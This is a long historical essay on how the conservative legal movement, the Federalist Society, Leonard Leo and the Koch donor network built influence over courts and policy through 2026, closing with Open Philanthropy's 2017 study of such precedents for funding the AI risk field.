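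The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm founded in 1991, chose clients who attracted much more sympathy than a large company with the same legal claim would have. They included hair braiders who could not legally work without a cosmetology licence, and Susette Kelo, whose house the city of New London, Connecticut, wanted to take for private development. The Supreme Court ruled against Kelo by five votes to four in 2005, but more than 40 states then tightened their laws on taking property.

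The founders of both firms had worked at the earlier firms that disappointed donors. Those of the Center for Individual Rights had worked together at the Washington Legal Foundation, and Chip Mellor and Clint Bolick, who founded the Institute for Justice, had worked at Mountain States. Southworth explains this pattern using the political scientist Robert Salisbury's observation that established groups train the people who later start rival ones. On this view, the early firms were more useful than their cases suggest, because they gave ambitious lawyers experience of what went wrong. However, Southworth mostly interviewed people whose organisations had survived, and there is no count of the lawyers who started similar firms and failed.

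The new firms openly said they had learned from the left. The founder of one libertarian group said he had "very, very consciously" followed the NAACP in planning a series of cases and staying with one area of law for years. As the groups multiplied, they also competed for money and credit. A lawyer at a religious liberty group compared them to people fishing in a small pond, where each new line leaves fewer fish for the others. Sometimes they took opposing sides in court. When the Supreme Court considered a Texas law against gay sex in 2003, the Institute for Justice and the libertarian Cato Institute supported the challenge, while more than a dozen conservative groups defended the law.

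### How the Federalist Society works

Lawyers who disagreed this sharply could still belong to the Federalist Society, because it took no side. Steven Calabresi and a few other students founded it as a small debating society at Yale Law School in 1981, with encouragement from the professors Robert Bork and Ralph Winter. Two of Calabresi's college friends, Lee Liberman and David McIntosh, started a chapter at the University of Chicago the same year, with advice from Antonin Scalia, then a professor there. The two chapters held a conference on federalism in 1982 with money from the Olin Foundation, the Institute for Educational Affairs and the Intercollegiate Studies Institute. Olin then paid for a speakers bureau and for help starting chapters at other schools.

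The society now has divisions for students, practising lawyers and professors, as well as practice groups for particular fields of law. A typical campus event is a lunchtime debate between a visiting conservative and a liberal professor from the school. Student chapters need little money because the national office can suggest a speaker and help with the cost. The society does not litigate, lobby or take official positions. In September 2026, for instance, the Federalist Society's *The Future of Birthright Citizenship* (2026) announced a discussion of what should follow a Supreme Court decision against the Trump administration.

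In his history of the movement, Teles identifies four functions of this modest programme. The society recruits students, because debates attract people who would not go to a political meeting. It trains them, because they have to defend their views against able opponents and hear legal theories their professors may not teach. It makes conservative ideas respectable, because a liberal professor who agrees to debate an idea concedes that it deserves an answer. It also creates social ties, so a student who organises a judge's visit may later apply to that judge for a clerkship, and years later hire someone she met at a conference.

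Horowitz became an early supporter of the Federalist Society and helped young members find posts in universities, large law firms and Republican administrations. The society could supply the talented lawyers he had called for without having to choose cases or risk embarrassing its donors by losing them. But its neutrality was limited. Its members were, by its own account, conservatives and libertarians who wanted to reform the legal order, and even a balanced debate can lead to contacts that mostly help one side.

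In *Ideas with Consequences* (2015), the political scientist Amanda Hollis-Brusky looked for the society's influence on Supreme Court opinions about guns, campaign finance and the limits of federal power. She compared the opinions with what members had argued at the society's conferences and in their scholarship, and recorded which members had taken part in the cases as lawyers, writers of briefs or judges. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), for example, the Court recognised an individual right to own a gun, a reading of the Constitution that scholars in the society's network had helped to develop. She argues that the society also acts as an audience for judges, because they care about the opinion of lawyers they know and respect.

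This is good evidence that ideas spread through the network, but it can't show what the justices would have written without it. Scalia, who wrote the *Heller* opinion, was already a prominent conservative scholar when he advised the Chicago students. The society may have mattered more for lawyers who were unknown when they joined, and for arguments that needed years of discussion before a court would take them seriously.

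### How the parts worked together in campaign finance law

Southworth's 2025 article lists ten famous rulings that conservative legal groups won at the Supreme Court under Chief Justice John Roberts. The latest is *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended courts' general deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. She examines campaign finance most closely, drawing on interviews with 52 lawyers from both sides.

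In the early 1970s the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published pamphlets in which Ralph Winter and his student John Bolton argued that limits on campaign spending violate freedom of speech. Opponents of the new federal limits used these arguments in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a challenge that Charles and David Koch helped fund. The Supreme Court struck down limits on independent spending but upheld limits on contributions to candidates.

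Two years later a bank challenged a Massachusetts law that restricted companies' spending on ballot measures. Pacific Legal and two other new conservative firms filed amicus briefs, arguing that the public has a right to hear what companies have to say. Powell, by then a justice, adopted this reasoning in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, a 5–4 decision that became a key precedent for *Citizens United* in 2010. Horowitz's 1980 report was therefore too harsh on the early firms. Their briefs had helped to win one of the movement's most valuable precedents two years earlier, though nobody could have known its value when he wrote.

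The campaign lost in 1990, when the Supreme Court allowed Michigan to stop companies from spending their general funds on candidate elections. But lawyers took the strong dissents by Scalia and Anthony Kennedy as an invitation to try again. Over the next decade they founded specialised groups, sought out appealing plaintiffs and brought small cases, each of which could build on the last. One lawyer called this taking the lowest-hanging fruit first. The Federalist Society's practice group on free speech and election law gave them a place to test arguments and coordinate. Gun rights and anti-abortion groups joined after their own disputes with election regulators, and the ACLU supported some of the challenges.

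The Supreme Court's language on campaign finance also changed. Words such as "censor", "ban" and "silence" appear only a handful of times in *Buckley* but, by Southworth's count, 90 times in Kennedy's majority opinion and Scalia's concurrence in *Citizens United*. The Institute for Justice then used that ruling to win the appeals court case that made super PACs possible.

Even so, much the same movement had lost in 2003, when the Court upheld most of a major campaign finance law with Justice Sandra Day O'Connor in the majority. Samuel Alito replaced her in 2006, shortly after Roberts became chief justice, and the challengers then won nearly every case. Southworth calls the justices the most important players, and this sequence supports her view. The legal groups had spent decades preparing arguments and precedents for a majority they did not yet have. That preparation may have helped a friendly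 Court move faster, but without the new justices it would probably have led to more dissents rather than wins.

Southworth also asks whom such lawyers represent. A firm that does not depend on its clients' fees can ignore its clients' wishes. The law professor Derrick Bell made this criticism of NAACP lawyers in 1976, arguing that they had pursued school desegregation while some Black parents cared more about better schools. Defenders of campaign finance law now similarly argue that the conservative groups, which claim to protect ordinary speakers, serve rich donors. Conservatives used to complain most loudly about activist lawyers changing the Constitution through the courts, and liberals now make the same complaint.

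### From debates to choosing judges

Soon after Horowitz's report, conservatives began to gain the influence over judges that he wanted. Calabresi, Liberman and McIntosh all took jobs in the Reagan administration, which looked for judges with a conservative approach to the law. But in 1990 George H. W. Bush nominated David Souter to the Supreme Court. Souter had written little on constitutional questions and turned out to vote mostly with the liberal justices.

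Many conservatives thought his son, George W. Bush, almost repeated the experience in October 2005, when he chose his White House counsel, Harriet Miers, to succeed O'Connor. Miers had a thin record on constitutional law and few ties to the movement. Bork and other conservative lawyers publicly attacked the choice, and she withdrew after 24 days. Bush then nominated Alito, a long-serving appeals judge whom the movement knew and trusted. The network had become strong enough to defeat a Republican president's nominee, and Alito's vote soon proved decisive in *Citizens United*. Miers might have voted the same way, but conservatives were no longer willing to take that risk.

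Leonard Leo, who had worked for the Federalist Society since the early 1990s, turned this wariness into a system for selecting judges. In 2016 many conservatives doubted that Donald Trump would appoint the judges they wanted. According to Axios' *Trump declares war on his own judicial legacy* (2025), Trump promised that March that his judges would be "all picked by the Federalist Society". He also took the unusual step of publishing a list of possible Supreme Court nominees, which Leo had helped draw up. The list reassured conservative voters and made it politically risky for Trump to choose anyone else. All three justices he appointed in his first term, Neil Gorsuch, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, came from lists Leo had curated.

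Deseret News (2025) notes that the society itself still does not back candidates, although five of the nine justices are known members and members recommended all three of Trump's appointees to him. Leo could advise a president in his own name while the society went on holding debates. Critics consider this distinction a fiction. *Trump's Spat with the Federalist Society Signals a Heightened Threat*, a hostile commentary from Democracy Docket, points out that 43 of the 51 people Trump nominated to the federal appeals courts in his first term (84%) were current or former members. This does not establish how many were chosen because of their membership. Ambitious conservative law students had good reason to join anyway, so the figure would be high even if the society had no influence.

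*We Don't Talk About Leonard*, ProPublica's investigation of Leo (Kroll, Bernstein and colleagues, 2023), describes what he built as a machine that remade the American legal system. Besides the lists, it included separate advocacy groups that ran advertisements supporting nominees. This work required much more money than student debates, and donors who wanted to stay anonymous could fund it.

The largest known gift came from Barre Seid, a Chicago manufacturer of electrical equipment. Seid gave his company, Tripp Lite, to the Marble Freedom Trust, a 501(c)(4) organisation that Leo controlled. The trust sold the company in 2021 for about $1.6 billion. If Seid had sold it himself and donated the proceeds, he would have owed up to $400 million in tax on the gain, by reporters' estimates. The trust owed none. It also did not have to name Seid, and the public did not know of the gift until journalists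 uncovered it in August 2022.

Seid's gift was well over a hundred times what conservative foundations are known to have spent on law and economics in the late 1980s. But the movement's cheap early work had already succeeded by the time it arrived, and it came too late to explain the Supreme Court's conservative majority, which Barrett's confirmation had secured in October 2020. The gift may do more to defend and extend what the movement has won, including outside the courts.

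### Trump's break with Leo

Leo and Trump had already fallen out in 2020, according to The New York Times' *Trump Bashing the Federalist Society Asserts Autonomy on Judge Picks* (2025). The public break came in May 2025. According to The Bulwark's *The Danger of Trump's Clash with the Conservative Legal Movement*, Trump first nominated Emil Bove, a Justice Department official whom the magazine considers more loyal to Trump than to conservative legal principles, to a federal appeals court. Then three trade judges, one of them a Trump appointee, ruled against his tariffs, and he turned on the people who had advised him.

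In a post, Trump called Leo a "sleazebag" who probably hated America, and said the Federalist Society had given him bad advice on many nominations. Leo replied that he was grateful to Trump for transforming the courts. Leo's position in the society by then is unclear. The ABA Journal called him co-chair of its board, while Bloomberg Government's *Trump's First Judicial Nominees Have Federalist Society Ties* (2025) called him its former chairman. Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, said Trump would no longer rely on the society for nominees. John Malcolm of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, thought this risked offending an ally for no reason, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's Attack on Ex-Federalist Society Chair Risks GOP Support*.

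Trump denounced the Federalist Society's network but evidently still struggled to find conservative judges outside it. The first five judicial nominees of his second term all reported belonging to the society, which they had joined in law school or at the start of their careers. Some conservatives in NOTUS's *Can Trump Usurp the Federalist Society?* warned that he had no other network to draw on. His own lawyers were one alternative, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump Chooses His Personal Lawyers for Federal Appeals Courts* found that his more recent nominees also included members of the society. In April 2026 a lawyer who had represented Trump in two cases faced questions about his links to Leo's groups when he sought confirmation as an appeals judge, as Bublé (2026) reports in *Trump's 8th Circ. Pick Pressed On Leonard Leo Ties*.

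Trump's quarrel with the justices worsened in 2026. In February the Supreme Court struck down his global tariffs, with Gorsuch and Barrett in the majority. Trump called the two disloyal and a disgrace, according to *After Trump's attacks, Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch determined to stay 'fearless'* (Davis, Dwyer and colleagues, 2026). In September the Court refused to allow a Postal Service rule that would have restricted mail-in ballots in the midterm elections. Ynet's *Trump attacks his own Supreme Court appointees over mail-in ballot voting ruling* (2026) reports that he then attacked all three of his appointees and praised Alito and Clarence Thomas, whom earlier presidents had chosen. When asked in an interview later that month, he said he regretted nominating the three and complained that they had voted against him too often, according to Reuters' *Trump says he regrets nominating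 Supreme Court Justices Gorsuch, Barrett and Kavanaugh* (2026).

In the same year as these defeats, the Court's conservative majority also greatly expanded presidential authority, as Law360's *The Year Donald Trump Won Big At The High Court* describes. Trump's appointees have helped him most where his aims match the legal views that got them onto Leo's lists. Once they had life tenure, neither Trump nor Leo could do much about cases in which those views conflicted with Trump's aims.

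## The Koch network and its limits, 1974–2026

Leonard Leo worked mainly on the courts, but Charles Koch wanted to shrink government as a whole. In a 1974 speech he listed ways government interfered with business, from "confiscatory taxation" and price controls to safety rules and land use laws. A Republican president had imposed the price controls, and Koch had little faith in either party. He told his audience that education and research would do more for free enterprise than political action. His brother David nevertheless ran for vice president as a Libertarian in 1980, and his ticket won about 1% of the vote. From then on the brothers relied on organisations that could influence the larger parties from outside.

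### Policy as a production line

Richard Fink, an economist who became Koch's top adviser, explained how these organisations were supposed to fit together in *The Structure of Social Change* (Fink, 2012), an essay first published in a magazine for donors in 1996. Universities, think tanks and citizen groups all asked the Koch foundations for money, he wrote, and each claimed to be the real source of change. Fink thought they were all partly right and that a donor should fund all three.

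Fink took his reasoning from Hayek's theory of production. In the standard example, Robinson Crusoe catches fish with his hands until he has saved enough food to spend some time making a net, which lets him catch far more. A modern economy does the same through long chains of firms, in which some produce raw materials, some make parts and others sell the finished goods. Fink applied this to policy, with scholars supplying abstract ideas, think tanks turning the ideas into proposals, and citizen groups presenting the proposals to the public and pressing politicians to adopt them. A donor who funds scholars, like Crusoe making his net, gives up quick results for larger ones later.

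| Stage | What it produces | The criticism Fink reports | Koch-funded examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Theories and research | Slow, and hard for outsiders to use | Institute for Humane Studies, programmes at George Mason University |
| Think tanks | Policy proposals | Too many papers, with success measured by press coverage | Mercatus Center, Cato Institute |
| Citizen groups | Public pressure and coalitions | Too ready to compromise for narrow goals | Citizens for a Sound Economy, then Americans for Prosperity |

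The Institute for Humane Studies is the oldest of these groups. F. A. Harper, who had worked for the Volker Fund, founded it in 1961 to find students interested in free markets and help them into academic careers. It moved to George Mason in 1985. The Mercatus Center also belongs to George Mason but works largely as a think tank. Fink's official biography dates it to 1978, although it began at Rutgers University under another name. In 2001 the White House asked the public which federal regulations it should reconsider and picked 23 of those suggested. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Mercatus had suggested 14 of them.

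Koch also helped found the Cato Institute in the 1970s. In 2012 he and David sued over ownership of its shares, which carried the right to choose its board. Many Cato scholars publicly opposed them, fearing that Cato would lose its independence from the Republican Party's allies. The settlement abolished the shares, and Cato's long-serving president retired. The brothers had funded Cato's early growth, but they could not easily take control of it once its staff had their own reputations.

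In 2018 George Mason University released gift agreements from 2003 to 2011, some of them with the Charles Koch Foundation, that had given donors a say in choosing or evaluating certain professors. The university's president admitted that the agreements fell short of his standards for academic independence. They show that the foundation wanted some influence over who the professors were, even though it believed in the free development of ideas. They don't prove that donors dictated anyone's research, since the university kept the final decision on appointments.

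Fink's analogy also leaves out the customer. In Hayek's economy, a firm that makes nets nobody wants will go out of business. The Koch donors could pay a professor, a think tank and a citizen group to work on the same idea, whether or not anyone outside the network wanted it. KochDocs, a website critical of the network, points out that Fink also doesn't mention the money that went to politicians' campaigns.

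### The donor seminars

The brothers could not pay for everything themselves, so in 2003 Charles Koch began holding seminars for other wealthy people. Fewer than 20 attended the first one, in Chicago. The meetings became twice-yearly weekends at expensive resorts, and by 2015 they drew about 450 people. According to documents that reporters obtained, the guests at Aspen in June 2010 included Richard DeVos, a co-founder of the sales company Amway, and the financiers Stephen Schwarzman and Ken Griffin. One session was about whether America was on the road to serfdom, a reference to Hayek's book. Elected officials and conservative judges also came to some of the meetings.

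The seminars combined political education with fundraising. Donors usually had to give at least $100,000 a year. From 2011 many of them gave through Freedom Partners, which the network had set up as a business league, a type of nonprofit that does not have to name its members publicly. Freedom Partners passed the money on to Americans for Prosperity and to groups aimed at particular voters, such as veterans, young people and Hispanics. By The Washington Post's count, the network raised about $400 million for the 2012 elections, but Barack Obama won a second term.

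Pooling the money let a central staff plan for several years at a time. *When Political Mega-Donors Join Forces* (Hertel-Fernandez, Skocpol and Sclar, 2022) compares the seminars with the Democracy Alliance, a club of liberal donors founded in 2005. The Alliance recommended groups, but its members chose which of them to support, so the money went to many separate organisations. The Koch donors gave up more of that choice, and their network was more tightly integrated as a result.

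In January 2015 network officials told donors that they planned to spend $889 million over 2015 and 2016. This budget covered universities, research and other work as well as elections, and Charles Koch later said that only about a third of it, or roughly $300 million, would go to politics. That was less than half of the $657 million that the Republican Party's three national committees had spent in the 2012 election cycle. Many people compared the committees' spending with the full $889 million and concluded that the network had outgrown the party.

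### A party beside the party

*The Koch Network and Republican Party Extremism* (Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez, 2016), the most thorough study of the network, examines staff and organisation as well as money. It compares the budgets of organisations on the American right in 2002 and 2014. The Republican Party's own committees controlled just over half of the combined budgets in 2002 and less than a third by 2014. Much of the growth outside the party came from the Koch network.

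Americans for Prosperity was the centre of that growth. It had paid directors in 15 states in 2007 and in 34 by 2015, and about 80% of Americans lived in those 34. By then it employed about 500 people and claimed more than two million volunteers. The national office hired the state directors and could dismiss them, and volunteers had no vote. In a conference version of the study, *The Koch Effect* (2016), Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez therefore describe the network as "cadre-led", meaning run by a core of trained staff.

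Like a party, the organisation had offices across the country, collected data on voters and worked both during and between elections. Many of its state directors had previously worked for Republican politicians, and some later did so again. But it did not nominate candidates, so it could press Republicans towards its own positions without needing majority support for them. Harvard University's *New Koch* (2016) quotes the study as saying that the network "operates on the scale of a national U.S. political party".

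In Tennessee, for example, the Republican governor, Bill Haslam, proposed in early 2015 to use federal money to extend health insurance to more of the poor. Hospitals and business groups supported him. Americans for Prosperity ran advertisements against Republican legislators who seemed willing to support the plan and brought activists to the state capitol. A state Senate committee rejected the plan within days. In such disputes the network opposed much of organised business as well as Democrats. *Billionaires against Big Business* (Skocpol 2016) uses the scores that the Koch network and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce gave members of Congress between 2007 and 2014 to show that the two increasingly disagreed.

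The evidence of what the network built is strong, but it is less clear what the network changed. Republicans were moving to the right before 2003, and primary voters, conservative broadcasters and other pressure groups pushed them the same way. Tennessee's legislators might have rejected the governor's plan anyway, since it relied on Obama's unpopular health law. Researchers also cannot simply compare states with and without a paid director, because the network chose where to work. It gave up on Oregon and New Mexico, where Democrats were strong, so the states where it stayed were probably more likely to adopt conservative policies even without it.

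### From a donor to a judgment

The connection between donors and a court decision is easier to trace in *Loper Bright*, the 2024 ruling against judges' deference to federal agencies. The Washington Post's *How Billionaire Charles Koch's Network Won a 40-year War to Curb Regulation* (Jouvenal, Swaine and Marimow, 2024) traces this connection using tax records, interviews and recordings of private meetings.

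The deference rule came from a 1984 case involving the oil company Chevron. A judge first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question in dispute. If it had not, the judge had to accept the agency's reading of the law as long as it was permissible, even if she thought another reading was better.

*Loper Bright* was a dispute over who should pay for observers on Atlantic herring boats. A federal law allowed regulators to put observers on fishing boats to collect data. It named three groups of vessels that had to bear the cost, and Atlantic herring boats were not among them. In 2020 the fisheries agency told many herring boats to pay anyway, at up to $710 a day, which it estimated could reduce an owner's annual return by up to 20%. If a judge found the law unclear but thought the fishermen had the better reading, the agency would win under the *Chevron* rule and the fishermen would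 win without it.

Two nonprofit law firms, Cause of Action and the New Civil Liberties Alliance, brought the challenges without charging the fishermen. Two former employees of Koch groups founded Cause of Action in 2011, and the Columbia law professor Philip Hamburger launched the Alliance in 2017. The Charles Koch Foundation provided $1 million of the $1.6 million the Alliance raised in its first year, according to the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of corporate power. Jouvenal and colleagues traced nearly $7.2 million from Koch-funded charities to the Alliance, about 35% of its budget, and more than $10.7 million to Cause of Action, nearly 60% of its budget since 2017.

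Bloomberg Government's *Big Donors Back New Group to Fight 'Deep State' at Supreme Court* (2024) gives a lower figure for the Alliance, just over $5 million. Bloomberg counted only money from the Charles Koch Foundation and the Charles Koch Institute, while the Post also included a fellowship programme and a trust connected to Stand Together, the nonprofit at the centre of Koch's philanthropy. The programme and the trust each gave the Alliance more than $1 million, which roughly accounts for the difference.

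The lawyers also had close ties to the network. Mark Chenoweth, who runs the Alliance, used to be an in-house lawyer at Koch Industries. His colleague John Vecchione had been president of Cause of Action. The Sierra Club's *Supreme Court Hears Koch-Backed Cases Designed to Unleash Deregulatory Bonanza* cites New York Times reporting that Cause of Action said it had no employees and that court records showed its lawyers worked for Americans for Prosperity. Ryan Mulvey, James Valvo and Eric Bolinder worked on Cause of Action's case, and the firm brought in Paul Clement, a former solicitor general, to argue it.

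The money made Mulvey's preparation possible. In 2015 Cause of Action had sued over similar fees for boats that catch bottom-dwelling fish, but a judge dismissed the case because it missed the 30-day deadline for challenging a new rule. Mulvey then followed the regional fisheries council's meetings for months, online and in person. In 2019 lawyers from the network went to a seafood trade fair in Boston to look for fishermen who objected to the coming rule. When it became official in 2020, both firms filed suit within 30 days. Few fishermen could have afforded this. Meghan Lapp, who worked for one of the fishing companies, said they did not have "the pockets" to go to the Supreme Court.

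At first the firms asked only for an end to the fees. Lower courts ruled for the government, relying at least partly on *Chevron*. But one appeals judge dissented, and in November 2022 the lawyers asked the Supreme Court to overturn the doctrine. The Court did so in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion relied mainly on a 1946 law that requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law" when they review an agency's action. The Court did not decide whether the firms had to pay the fees, and sent both cases back to the lower courts.

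Koch money clearly paid for these lawsuits, but it did not produce the argument. Hamburger published a 650-page book against the powers of federal agencies in 2014, three years before his first Koch grant. Roberts quoted a 1989 article by Cass Sunstein, a liberal law professor, which argued that an unclear law does not by itself give an agency the power to interpret it. In a separate opinion, Gorsuch cited Hamburger and the legal historian Aditya Bamzai, who had studied how nineteenth-century judges treated officials' views. Antonin Scalia had championed *Chevron* early on but came to doubt it. Scholars had written much of the theory before the donor paid the people who took it to court, whereas Fink's production line suggests that a donor has to pay for the theory first.

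The network's contribution to the justices' votes is harder to establish. Americans for Prosperity campaigned for the confirmation of Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett, and all three voted to overturn *Chevron*. But Republicans controlled the Senate each time and had strong reasons of their own to confirm a Republican president's nominees. Kavanaugh and Gorsuch had both criticised *Chevron* in 2016, before Trump took office. The Supreme Court last deferred to an agency under the doctrine in that same year.

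Critics have looked hardest at Clarence Thomas, who wrote an opinion in 2005 that strengthened *Chevron* and repudiated that opinion in 2020. ProPublica revealed in 2023 that he had spoken at a Koch donor summit in 2018 and had often met the brothers at an annual retreat in California. The 2018 speech cannot have prompted his doubts about *Chevron*, because in 2015 he had already questioned whether the doctrine was constitutional. But he had been attending the retreat for many years by then, so the earlier date does not rule out the Kochs' influence.

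The Court might well have overturned *Chevron* without Koch's money. More than two dozen states, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and many other conservative groups supported the fishermen, and any of them could have helped with a different case. The money probably mainly affected which case reached the justices and how soon. Hamburger told the Post that his group does not accept donations for particular lawsuits, and called the idea that Koch drove its agenda "simplistic". Documented's *'Get the Right Cases to the Supreme Court'* quotes Stand Together's defence that the case was about restoring Congress's power to make laws.

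Lisa Graves, who runs a progressive research group, objects that the fishermen put a sympathetic face on a campaign by one of the world's richest men. The law professor Jonathan Adler told Bloomberg Government that conservative money for conservative groups "is kind of a dog bites man story". Accountable.US, the watchdog that traced some of the Alliance's donors, had itself received $2.05 million from a fund for progressive causes. These points answer a complaint that the donors exist, but not Graves's objection, which is about how much the public could see while the case was under way.

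A week before the judgment, the network was already planning its next steps. The State Policy Network, which coordinates conservative think tanks in the states, held a conference call about a "hit list" of regulations to challenge. The speaker recommended using as a guide the briefs in which *Chevron*'s defenders had told the Court which rules would be at risk without it. In the two months after the decision, federal appeals judges cited it at least 26 times, and the government won only four of those cases. Some of these rulings might have gone the same way under *Chevron*. Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin (2024), in *After Chevron*, warn against overstating the decision's significance. Congress may still expressly give an agency discretion, and earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron* remain in force.

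The same speaker expected the next attack to target Congress's right to delegate broad powers to agencies. In June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge by six votes to three, in a case about a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett, who had voted to overturn *Chevron*, sided with the government.

### The charge of a secret plan

Two well-known books present the network as more deliberate and more successful than this record suggests. In *Dark Money* (2016), the New Yorker journalist Jane Mayer argues that the Kochs and a few other rich families used tax-exempt groups to move American politics to the right while hiding their part in it. She also argues that the policies they promoted served their business interests. When she made a similar case in a 2010 article, David Koch called it hateful and plain wrong. He added that if the brothers'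 beliefs were secret, theirs was the worst covert operation in history.

The Koch brothers' opinions were never secret, and Charles had been giving speeches about them since the 1970s. Their payments were much harder to see, and Mayer's book is strongest where it traces them from one group to the next. It is less convincing on results, because the network spent $400 million and still lost the 2012 presidential election, so it did not control American politics. Mayer also suspected that the brothers' support for criminal justice reform was partly public relations. But whatever its motives, the network worked with liberal groups to help pass a 2018 federal law that shortened some prison sentences.

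In *Democracy in Chains* (2017), the historian Nancy MacLean made the bolder claim that the network's strategy came from James Buchanan, a Nobel Prize-winning economist who studied how voters and officials pursue their own interests. Buchanan founded a research centre at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s, when the state was resisting the racial integration of its schools, and he and a colleague proposed that the state pay for private schooling. In MacLean's account, he wanted constitutional rules to protect property owners from democratic majorities, and Koch later adopted this plan and pursued it by stealth because most voters would reject it.

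Libertarian scholars checked MacLean's footnotes and found serious problems. She quotes the economist Tyler Cowen as writing that weaker checks and balances would increase the chance of a very good outcome, but omits the rest of his sentence, which says they would also increase the chance of a very bad one. Others found no evidence that Buchanan took his ideas from the Southern writers she links him to. MacLean replied that many of her critics had ties to Koch-funded organisations. Those ties are a good reason to check the critics' work carefully, but they don't justify leaving out half of Cowen's sentence.

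Her reply is also weak against criticism from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Steven Teles, who don't share Buchanan's politics. In a 2017 Vox article, they wrote that MacLean was wrong about the fundamentals as well as the details. They thought her story of a hidden master plan would mislead people on the left who wanted to understand how the right had organised. Her story also conflicts with Teles's own finding that conservative lawyers and donors worked by trial and error.

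MacLean's own evidence suggests that Buchanan and Koch were uneasy partners. Koch gave millions of dollars to a centre at George Mason that bore Buchanan's name, but in 1998 Buchanan complained that Fink and others were using it for political ends. Koch found Buchanan's ideas useful, and Buchanan's colleagues needed the money. The documents fit this weaker connection better than they fit a shared plan.

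### What the donors could not control

In August 2015 five Republican presidential candidates, including Jeb Bush and Marco Rubio, attended a Koch seminar in California. Donald Trump, who did not attend, wished good luck to the candidates who had gone to beg the Koch brothers for money and asked whether they were puppets. He beat all five for the nomination. Charles Koch compared choosing between Trump and Hillary Clinton to choosing between cancer and a heart attack, and the network stayed out of the presidential race.

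The network had trained people in its views, but it could not decide which politicians they would work for. Corey Lewandowski, a former New Hampshire director of Americans for Prosperity, ran Trump's campaign for much of the 2016 primaries. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who interviewed Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez that year, noted that Marc Short had left Freedom Partners to work for Rubio. Short later became Trump's director of legislative affairs. Donald McGahn, a former lawyer for Freedom Partners, became White House counsel and gave Hamburger's writings to the staff who helped choose judges.

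Christopher Leonard, who wrote a history of Koch Industries, told the Post that the network tried to block what it disliked about Trump and supported the rest. It spent heavily to promote his conservative judges and his 2017 tax cuts, which Congress passed. It opposed his tariffs and his restrictions on immigration. In 2018 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for free trade and pressed for legal status for immigrants who had arrived as children. Trump replied that the "globalist Koch Brothers" had become a joke among real Republicans. The network failed to stop the tariffs or the immigration restrictions, and Congress did not pass the legal status measure.

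Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez had emphasised that the network's economic views were further to the right than those of many Republican voters. The network could win on questions that voters paid little attention to, such as how judges should read unclear statutes. But trade and immigration were central to Trump's appeal, and primary voters agreed with him on both. A state director could still threaten a Republican legislator with bad publicity, but that mattered little if Trump threatened to back a rival.

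In November 2020, Charles Koch said "Boy, did we screw up!", as Fortune reported. He was referring to the network's close involvement with one party, which he thought had deepened political division. Yet the network's next large political project was to try to choose the Republican presidential nominee. Americans for Prosperity's super PAC raised more than $70 million in the first half of 2023. That November it made its first endorsement in a presidential primary, backing Nikki Haley, a former governor of South Carolina.

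Haley gained a large field organisation seven weeks before the first vote, but she came third in Iowa and lost New Hampshire. In February 2024 she lost her own state by about 20 points, and the super PAC stopped spending on her the next day. Its staff and volunteers could knock on doors and tell voters about her, but most Republican voters already knew Trump and preferred him.

Koch alumni reached senior posts in Trump's first term even though their former employer had opposed him. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Trump retaliated by asking people not to recommend anyone who had worked for "Americans for No Prosperity", his name for the network's Americans for Prosperity. Experience at the network could now count against candidates, which shows how much a talent pipeline depends on the goodwill of whoever does the hiring.

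The Koch network and Trump still agreed on taxes and regulation. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to use *Loper Bright* and other decisions to find rules they could repeal. Americans for Prosperity spent $20 million campaigning to extend the 2017 tax cuts, and Congress extended them that July. But the same law gave about $170 billion to immigration enforcement and border security, mostly for a policy of mass deportation that Cato's scholars strongly opposed. The donors could campaign for the tax cuts, but Trump and the Republican leaders in Congress decided what else went into the bill.

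In April 2025 the New Civil Liberties Alliance, an ally of the Koch network, filed one of the first lawsuits against Trump's new tariffs, on behalf of a small stationery company in Florida. The Supreme Court struck down the global tariffs in February 2026, in cases that other lawyers had brought, and Trump announced replacements under a different law the same day.

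## How AI safety funders studied these precedents and built their own network, 2015–2026

In April 2017, Open Philanthropy published a study of how earlier donors had built up new fields of research and advocacy. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote it, worked for the funder and later led its grantmaking on AI governance. Open Philanthropy had recently begun funding work on severe risks from AI, which few people then studied, and Muehlhauser expected to apply his findings there first.

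### Muehlhauser's study

Muehlhauser chose his cases mainly because they resembled the young AI risk field as the funder saw it in mid-2016, and because the sources were good. He studied bioethics most thoroughly. The other cases included free-market economics, environmentalism, geriatrics and the conservative legal movement. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the legal movement. He read Teles's history, consulted a few other sources that broadly agreed with it, and took Teles's account as a reasonable best guess for an outsider. He thought Teles's book might be the most impressive of the more than 50 he read or skimmed for the project.

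His main finding was that donors had already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, and that these often worked. Donors could grow an academic subject by paying for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, or an advocacy movement by paying for student clubs, local meetings and popular media.

The word "often" may be too strong, because historians write more about fields that grew than about fields that failed. Muehlhauser did include two that had barely grown: cryonics, which freezes the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology, which aims to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines. Advocates of both sought public support before doing much technical work, and they were dismissive of neighbouring sciences, whose members then shut them out. But Muehlhauser acknowledged that the fields may have stayed small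 because their ideas were not feasible.

Bioethics was a more encouraging precedent. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised ethical questions that most American doctors did not want to spend time on, so philosophers and theologians took them up. Foundations helped pay for the first institutes. When courts and government commissions needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists were ready to advise them. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984 about 84% of schools did. Muehlhauser estimated that $10 million to $20 million from donors and other early funders had played a major part in the change, though he thought the funders had been lucky.

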